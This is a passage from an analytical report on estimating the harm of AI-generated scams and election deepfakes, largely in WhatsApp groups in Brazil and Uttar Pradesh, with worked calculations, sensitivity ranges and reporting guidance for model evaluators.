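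People who reported an AI link in investment complaints lost about $145,000 on average, compared with $117,000 for those who didn't. The $28,000 difference is not a reliable measure of AI's effect, because people who lose more may investigate more thoroughly and write more detailed complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

Reported losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller may clone a relative's voice, were far smaller, at just over $5 million. Data donation detects almost none of this fraud, so complaint records are one of the few ways to find it.

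The loss due to AI is smaller than the total loss in cases that involved AI. OpenAI found that gangs mostly added its models to existing schemes, to translate and write messages. They could have done some of this with older translation software or more staff. Researchers could estimate the loss due to AI by comparing the change in a gang's takings after OpenAI banned its accounts with the change for similar gangs that kept their access. But WhatsApp also banned the Cambodian gang's groups, so it would be unclear which ban caused any drop in its takings. The gang could also switch to another company's model.

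### What incident counts leave out

An incident database can supply cases to trace, but its totals are much less useful. OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) is a good lead. It describes a court order against a video that falsely showed a presidential candidate with a banker. The order shows that a court judged the video unlawful, but not that the video changed anyone's vote.

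The OECD entry based on McAfee's survey contains no event to trace. Its summary gives the share of respondents who lost money as 18%, but according to its explanation only 31% of the scam victims did, which is under 6% of respondents. Counting both this entry and the court case as incidents would mix a survey result with a specific event.

The most widely quoted tally is by Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software. It found 235 election deepfake incidents in 46 countries, as reported by Gibson (2026) in *Surge in election-related deepfakes*. All of them had appeared in the news. The United States accounts for 87 and India, with four times the population, for 19, probably more because of differences in news coverage than in the number of deepfakes.

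Messaging apps, phone calls and websites together account for only about 5% of the incidents in the tally with a known channel, compared with 84% for social media and 11% for news media. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) reports a much larger role for WhatsApp. It describes a search of news, social networks and 290 public WhatsApp groups for mentions of deepfakes, which found 78 confirmed or alleged cases in six months, a third of Surfshark's total for the whole world since 2020. WhatsApp was the main channel in 25 of the 44 cases for which DFRLab names a platform.

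DFRLab's count includes only items that somebody had called a deepfake or AI, and in about a fifth of cases the researchers could not get the original file.

A fall in a platform's share of false content can also mislead, because the number of fakes on the platform may still be rising. Agência Brasil reports that WhatsApp's share of false content in a Brazilian survey fell from almost 90% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. Over the same period, the number of AI-made fakes roughly quadrupled. If WhatsApp's share of those fakes was the same as its share of all false content, the number on WhatsApp about doubled.

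Counts also depend on what the compiler treats as one incident. Surfshark counts 28 American incidents for 2024, while the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* lists 36 deepfakes related to that year's US elections. A compiler could count the shortened kidnapping film as one item, several killings or hundreds of news reports. A database that lists items, events and reports separately avoids counting the same harm repeatedly.

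Population figures are even worse. Surfshark's *Global map* (2025) carries the headline that election deepfakes "reached 3.8B people", which is the combined population of the 38 countries where Surfshark had found at least one. A single obscure clip in India would add more than a billion people to that total.

A tally of deepfakes also omits cheapfakes, the simpler edits needed for comparison. Fact-checkers identified 35 altered items in the Philippines' 2025 campaign. *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025) classed 11 of them as likely deepfakes and 24, about two-thirds, as cheapfakes.

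### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

AI can also do harm when nobody has made a fake. Once people know that voices can be cloned, a politician can dismiss a damaging but real recording as AI-generated, an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". Voters lose true information, but no individual can point to a loss, and detectors have no synthetic file to find.

DFRLab describes two cases from Brazil's 2024 local elections in which a candidate may have dismissed a genuine recording that circulated on WhatsApp. In Fortaleza, a candidate denied being the person heard discussing payments to pastors and community leaders for votes, and experts and detection tools could not settle the matter. In Palmas, a candidate disputed a recording of a voice insulting an employee, and the case was still under investigation when DFRLab published its report. Neither can be counted as a confirmed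 case, because nobody has shown that the audio was genuine.

To confirm that a real recording was dismissed as fake, researchers need proof of authenticity that doesn't depend on a detector, such as the original file on the phone that recorded it, a second recording of the same event or a later admission. The café video of Israel's prime minister is a confirmed case. Researchers would then need evidence that the dismissal worked, for example that people who heard it believed the recording less, or that an investigator dropped a case because of it.

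Researchers also have to account for ordinary lying, since politicians denied recordings long before AI. An experiment could play an authenticated recording alone to one group, with the denial "I never said that" to a second, and with the claim "AI made that" to a third. If 60%, 50% and 45% of the groups, respectively, believed the recording, the AI claim would have lowered belief by 15 percentage points, but only five of those points would be due to blaming AI rather than simply denying the recording.

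Courthouse News reports that Brazil's electoral court has decided that when manipulation is hard to demonstrate, the person who posted the material may have to prove it is authentic. This should help the victims of convincing fakes. But someone who posts a genuine voice note they received through a chain of forwards usually can't say who recorded it, so the rule may also make real leaks easier to suppress.

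Researchers could count how often members of donated chats answer an authenticated recording with some version of "that's AI". If the rate rose over several years for recordings of similar quality, that would be fairly good evidence that true material had become easier to dismiss. The count would miss members who doubted a recording but didn't say so.

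## Combining the sources into an estimate of harm

Without platform data, an analyst has to take each term of the harm equation from a different source and then multiply the terms. Most of the time goes into judging how far each number applies outside the place where researchers measured it, and which number contributes most of the estimate's uncertainty.

### Reach and persuasiveness

Most research on persuasion measures the effect $e$ by showing people a message and asking what they think afterwards. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that this neglects exposure, which varies more. High-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose an ordinary video reaches 500,000 people and changes the views of 0.5% of them,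 or 2,500 people. A video that is three times as persuasive but reaches only 5,000 people changes the views of 75.

Experiments on AI support the claim about persuasiveness. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, unrestricted AI was less than three times as persuasive as a random member of the public and a little over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 720 messages from 24 models of very different sizes and found that increases in size added less and less persuasiveness.

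Reach varies more, even within one type of content. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* reports the spread of its estimates as well as their averages. Under the tree formula, a propaganda item one standard deviation above average in both breadth and depth reaches about 3,200 groups, while an item one standard deviation below average in both reaches about 300. Some of that elevenfold gap is probably estimation error, since the researchers could see only about 2% of groups.

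One objection is that AI may change both terms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* notes that generative AI cuts the cost of creating misinformation but not of distributing it. That holds for a forwarded picture, but AI-run accounts could do some of the distributing. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the top 1% of posts by engagement as among all flagged image posts, and the ratio for videos was 1.25.

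Conversation could also raise $e$ well above its value for a single message. In the debating experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. If AI doubled both reach and effect, total persuasion would quadruple.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) nevertheless expects AI mostly to reinforce existing patterns of exposure, and to matter more by making content easier to produce for actors with few resources. This seems the better default assumption for forwarded content, but it is a weaker guide to AI-run accounts and chatbots, which don't depend on anyone forwarding their messages.

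### Estimating the items nobody collected

With two independent collections, an analyst can use their overlap to estimate how many items both have missed. Suppose source A, a tipline, holds 200 different AI-generated items, source B, a set of public groups, holds 150, and 60 items are in both. B caught 60 of A's 200 items, or 30%. If B also caught 30% of everything in circulation, its 150 items imply a total of 500:

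$$\hat{M} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{60} = 500$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the two collections and $m$ is the number of shared items. Together, the sources contain 290 different items, so about 210 of the estimated 500 are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next. Chance alone could put the estimated total anywhere from about 420 to 580.

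The formula assumes that an item in A is no more likely than any other to be in B. That is rarely true of messages, because a popular item is more likely to reach both a tipline and a public group. The following invented case produces exactly the same counts:

| | In circulation | In A | In B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular items | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Obscure items | 2,400 | 120 | 80 | 4 |
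| All items | 2,500 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

The true total is five times the estimate and far outside the margin of error. Nearly all the overlap comes from popular items, so B appears to have caught 30% of all items when it caught only 6%.

Applying the formula to popular and obscure items separately gives the right answer here. An analyst could divide them by forwarding label or by number of shares. But the estimate for obscure items then depends on four matches, and could vary by chance from about 900 to 8,800.

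Other errors make the total too high. If the matching software recognises only 45 of the 60 shared items, the estimate rises from 500 to 667. The estimate is also too high if the two sources serve different language communities and so rarely receive the same item. Some messages, such as a cloned relative's voice in a one-to-one chat, may have no chance of entering either collection, in which case the formula leaves them out.

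India's 2019 election provides a real pair of sources. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) counts 34,655 different images at the tipline and about 977,000 in the public groups. The groups contained a match for a quarter of the tipline's image clusters, so the simple calculation gives 977,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 3.9 million different images in circulation. This figure is unreliable because the 25% refers to clusters of similar images, while the 977,000 refers to individual images. The tipline also received two-thirds of the most popular images in the groups but probably only a small share of the rest, which makes the estimate too low.

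The two sources can miss most of the items without missing most of the harm. If each popular item in the invented case gets 1,000 viewings and each obscure one gets ten, the sources miss 88% of the items but only 23% of the viewings. Estimating the popular items well is therefore more useful for the harm equation than counting every obscure one.

### A worked estimate for Uttar Pradesh

The donated messages from Uttar Pradesh allow a full calculation for political AI images. The collection behind Chauchard and Garimella's prevalence estimate contains 2.1 million images from 3,547 donors, or about 592 images per donor. About 1.1% of images were AI-generated, and 3.7% of the AI images were political:

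$$592 \times 0.011 \times 0.037 \approx 0.24$$

Donors therefore received an average of about 0.25 political AI images each. The donation tool copied at most four months of each person's messages, so this figure covers a few months around the 2024 election. If the images were spread evenly, about one donor in five would have received at least one.

At 0.24 each, a million people like these donors would receive about 241,000 deliveries. This estimate can't be scaled up to Uttar Pradesh's whole population, which Nemani and Garimella give as over 220 million, because many residents have no smartphone or hardly use WhatsApp.

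The next step is to convert deliveries to viewings. There seems to be no measurement of what share of group images people look at, so the central estimate uses 50%, which gives about 120,000 viewings.

The last step requires an estimate of the share of viewings that change someone's side on a political question. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert chatbot raised support for a policy by about 2 percentage points per person reached (1 ÷ 0.51), but the interval around that estimate includes zero. The trials that removed all multimedia from people's phones found no clear effect on beliefs either. A single picture in a busy group probably has less effect than a chatbot that raises the subject itself. A central guess of 0.5% gives about 600 changed views per million people, or 0.06%.

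The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- **Overlapping groups.** If two donors belong to the same group and the collection stores its messages once, dividing by the number of donors understates what each received. With an average of 1.2 donors per group, the 592 would become about 710.
- **Images outside the collection.** Small groups, quiet groups, one-to-one chats and groups that donors withheld are all missing.
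- **Video.** The related collection in *Structural Dynamics* has 404,434 videos alongside 2.1 million images. If AI made the same share of both, omitting video would hide only about a sixth of the AI items. But much of the political content is video, so the loss is probably larger.
- **Text and audio.** Nobody has a usable AI share for either.
- **Growth since 2024.** Image and video generators have become much better and cheaper.

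Nearly all of these omissions make the estimate too low. The choice of donors could push it either way.

### Varying the assumptions

To see which assumption matters most, an analyst changes one at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The range for the AI share comes from the study's 95% interval, and the other two ranges are judgements.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Changed views per million |
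|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of images | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 490 to 990 |
| Share of deliveries viewed | 25% | 50% | 90% | 300 to 1,080 |
| Viewings that change a view | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% | 60 to 2,410 |

Setting all three assumptions low gives 25 changed views per million, and setting them all high gives 7,100, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Treating each row as an independent 95% range on a logarithmic scale gives a combined range of about 60 to 3,000. The effect per viewing accounts for 87% of the spread. Current evidence can't rule out that this effect is zero, in which case the total would also be zero.

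The table is consistent with the argument that exposure matters more than persuasiveness, because that argument is about differences between items and the table shows uncertainty about an average. Researchers have counted the images that reached these phones, but they have not measured how one forwarded image affects the person who sees it. For an analyst who wants to know which of two videos did more damage, reach is still the first thing to find out.

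The table also holds the political share at 3.7%, which could be badly wrong because it comes from only about 55 confirmed images, and realistic political fakes are probably harder to find than religious art. If the search caught only 20% of political AI images, each donor received about 0.77 of them, and the central estimate rises from 600 to 1,900. Measuring the search's recall separately for political images would therefore be more useful than narrowing the interval around 1.1%.

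### People who already agree

An effect averaged over all viewers depends on how many of them already held the promoted view. The persuasion rate removes this dependence. It is the share of people who change sides among those who see a message and don't already agree with it:

$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{(x_T - x_C)(1 - y_C)}$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treated and control groups that hold the view afterwards, and $x_T$ and $x_C$ are the shares that saw the message. In the central estimate, seeing the message changes the minds of 0.5% of viewers. If half of people would have agreed anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.005 ÷ 0.5, or 1%.

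The real audience was probably more sympathetic than that. Most of the partisan AI images favoured the ruling BJP, and Hindu nationalist groups contained more than their share of AI images. If 80% of viewers already agreed, a persuasion rate of 1% would mean that only 0.2% of all viewers were persuaded, and the total would fall from 600 to about 240 per million. The images might still encourage supporters to vote or donate, which this calculation doesn't count.

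The term $x_T - x_C$ matters when an effect comes from a field study. *Blameocracy* (Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini, 2026) found that support for a member of the US House rose by 1 percentage point in the week after a day when the member's tweets consisted entirely of blame. That is an average over all survey respondents, many of whom presumably never saw the tweets, so using it as the effect of one viewing would set $e$ too low.

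The rise also faded within two weeks, so any total should include the time at which it applies. If 40% of the effect remained after a month, as in the British chatbot experiments, 600 changed views would fall to 240. Repeated exposure could raise the total. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers have generally accepted both that media effects decay quickly and that they accumulate over several exposures. Accumulation hardly matters at 0.24 images per person, but it would if that figure grew tenfold, because most people would then see several.

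### Subtracting what cheapfakes would have done

The 600 changed views include some that cheapfakes would have produced anyway. Let $s$ be the share of AI items that would have had a substitute made without AI, and $r$ the total effect of a substitute relative to the AI version, counting both its reach and its persuasiveness. The part attributable to AI is then

$$H_{\text{AI}} = H \times (1 - s \times r)$$

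Substitutes for AI-generated content were plentiful. In 2019, before generative AI was widely used, around 10% of the images shared in Indian public political groups were known misinformation, according to the published version of the study by Garimella and Eckles (the preprint had 13%). During the 2024 election, the news site Context reported that deepfakes were still rare on Indian social media and that almost anyone could make a cheapfake.

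The value of $s$ depends on who made the item. The BJP has a large, professional social media operation and could have produced most of its pictures without AI. Without AI, a village candidate with no designer might have produced nothing. Suppose 84% of the effect comes from images by professionals, with $s = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, and the rest from images by small actors, with $s = 0.3$ and $r = 0.9$. AI then accounts for about 120 of the 600 changed views, and more than half of those come from the small actors' images. Ordinary supporters with no design skills probably made some of the pro-BJP images, which would raise the number attributed to AI.

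The result can be negative. AI images were less likely than others to go viral in the Uttar Pradesh groups. If 90% of the AI images had a handmade substitute that would have had 1.2 times the effect, using AI would have reduced the total by 8%.

Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of flagged posts on X with AI-generated media rose steadily while the number with conventionally edited media stayed fairly stable. This suggests that AI content mostly added to the older kind rather than replacing it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because if people were writing more notes overall, the rate for conventionally edited media could have fallen even though the count stayed fairly stable.

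### Rare and severe harms

Killings and small average shifts in opinion should not be added into one total. The BBC counted 31 deaths over two years in attacks linked to rumours in India, which had roughly 400 million WhatsApp users. At that rate, the expected number of deaths in a donation study of 3,547 people is about 0.0003, so the study would almost certainly record none, whether the risk had doubled or disappeared.

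Finding no cases in a sample is weak reassurance. As a rule of thumb, if none of $n$ independent groups has an incident, the true rate could be as high as $3/n$ at 95% confidence. If researchers linked none of 6,000 groups to an attack, the true rate of such links could still be as high as one group in 2,000, or 500 per million.

For these harms, it seems best to report traced incidents, graded by the strength of the evidence. An analyst can add a scenario, such as a convincing local kidnapping video in a district with a recent history of mob attacks, but should report its probability and severity separately. Multiplying a guessed probability by a large number of deaths gives a figure that looks like a measurement but is only as reliable as the guessed probability.

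Close elections are an intermediate case. If 0.06% of people switch sides, the margin changes by 0.12 percentage points, which rarely decides a national election but could decide a local one. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) mentions a mayoral candidate in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for losing. To test such a claim, researchers would need the winning margin and the number of local voters who saw the advertisement, which a national average doesn't provide.

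### Bringing old figures up to date

The private-group data are more than two years old, so it is tempting to update them with trends from open platforms. The simplest method multiplies the old share by the growth seen elsewhere:

$$\text{private share now} = \text{private share then} \times \frac{\text{open-platform level now}}{\text{open-platform level then}}$$

Chrysidis and colleagues have one of the best data series for this. They selected about 66,000 pairs of notes and posts involving images and 86,000 involving video from 1.8 million Community Notes written about misleading posts between January 2021 and January 2026. They used keyword searches and an AI model to sort the posts into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated. A manual check of 600 pairs agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the category. AI-generated media made up 16.3% of the image set and 12.8% of the video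 set.

The number of AI-generated images rose 44%, from 3,822 in 2024 to 5,520 in 2025. Applying that growth to Uttar Pradesh would raise the AI share from 1.1% to 1.6%. Applying the fourfold rise in AI-made fakes that Lupa reported for Brazil would raise the share to 4.4%. These shares would put the central estimate between 870 and 2,400 changed views per million, before subtracting the effect of substitutes. Even with a range of 0.9% to 7.2% for the AI share, the effect per viewing would account for about 70% of the spread.

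The transfer may fail because Community Notes cover posts that somebody considered misleading, whereas most AI images in the Uttar Pradesh groups were greetings and religious art. Deceptive images and greetings could grow at different rates. Fact-checkers' lists have the same problem. Alt News' *Year in Review* reports that 10 of the 39 AI-generated items it checked in 2025 (26%) included political parties, whereas only 3.7% of the AI images in private groups were political.

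X and WhatsApp also spread content differently. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts on X attracted mostly likes, while miscaptioned posts drew relatively more replies and reposts. A like on X can help a post reach strangers, but a heart reaction in a WhatsApp family group doesn't forward the picture to anyone. This may partly explain why AI images were over-represented among viral posts on X but under-represented among viral images on WhatsApp.

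Levels of AI-generated content transfer between settings even less well than trends. *Measuring Generative AI Content* cites an estimate that roughly 12% of images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-generated. In the Uttar Pradesh groups, political AI images were about 0.04% of all images. If 16% of the images were political, the same share as for all content in Nemani and Garimella's sample, only about 0.25% of political images were AI-generated. Using the US figure would have made the estimate for these groups nearly 50 times as high.

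Falling detector recall complicates any comparison over time. Chrysidis and colleagues found that, on images from Community Notes, the recall of the specialised detector RINE fell from 75% in early 2023 to 39% in late 2025. The recall of Gemma 3 27B, the model that did the first screening in Uttar Pradesh, fell from 82% to 62%. A team that repeated the search today with the old correction could miss up to a quarter of the growth because of the first screening alone.

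Searching private groups for specific items found on open platforms is safer than assuming that rates measured on open platforms apply to private groups. BOOM's *The Reel Election* describes a report on the 2026 election in the Indian state of Assam that found at least 432 AI-generated posts on Facebook and Instagram, with over 45 million views in total. According to the report, such content then moved into WhatsApp groups. Researchers could compute perceptual hashes of those posts and search for them in newly donated messages from Assam. The share they found would show how much of the open-platform material had reached private chats, but not how much AI content existed only there.

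### What a model evaluator should report

A model evaluator, someone who tests what an AI model can do and what harm it might cause, usually has good data on persuasiveness and very little on exposure. A result such as "the model moves opinion by ten points" is easily mistaken for a forecast of harm. Reporting the following details alongside it would let readers see how much of any forecast comes from measurement:

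| Detail | What to state | In the Uttar Pradesh estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who the figure covers, how researchers recruited them and who refused | WhatsApp users who agreed to donate; no quota for women |
| Language | The languages of the messages, the detector test and the persuasion test | Donated images from a mainly Hindi-speaking state; effect partly based on an American chatbot study |
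| Denominator | What the percentage is a share of, and over what period | Images in eligible groups over at most four months in 2024 |
| Detector recall | Recall for each type of content, with the date and the generators tested | About 0.64 overall; unknown for political images |
| Exposure evidence | Whether anyone measured viewing, or only delivery | Delivery measured; 50% viewing assumed |
| Comparison | What people would have made or seen without AI | Assumed substitutes; about 120 of 600 changed views attributable to AI |
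| Range | Low, central and high results, and the assumption that matters most | 60 to 3,000 changed views per million, before subtracting substitutes; effect per viewing matters most |

An evaluator of a single model also has to estimate the share of AI items that model produces and what its users would do without it. If one model makes a tenth of the AI images in a set of groups and four in five of its users would switch to another generator, withdrawing it would remove only about 2% of the AI images in those groups.
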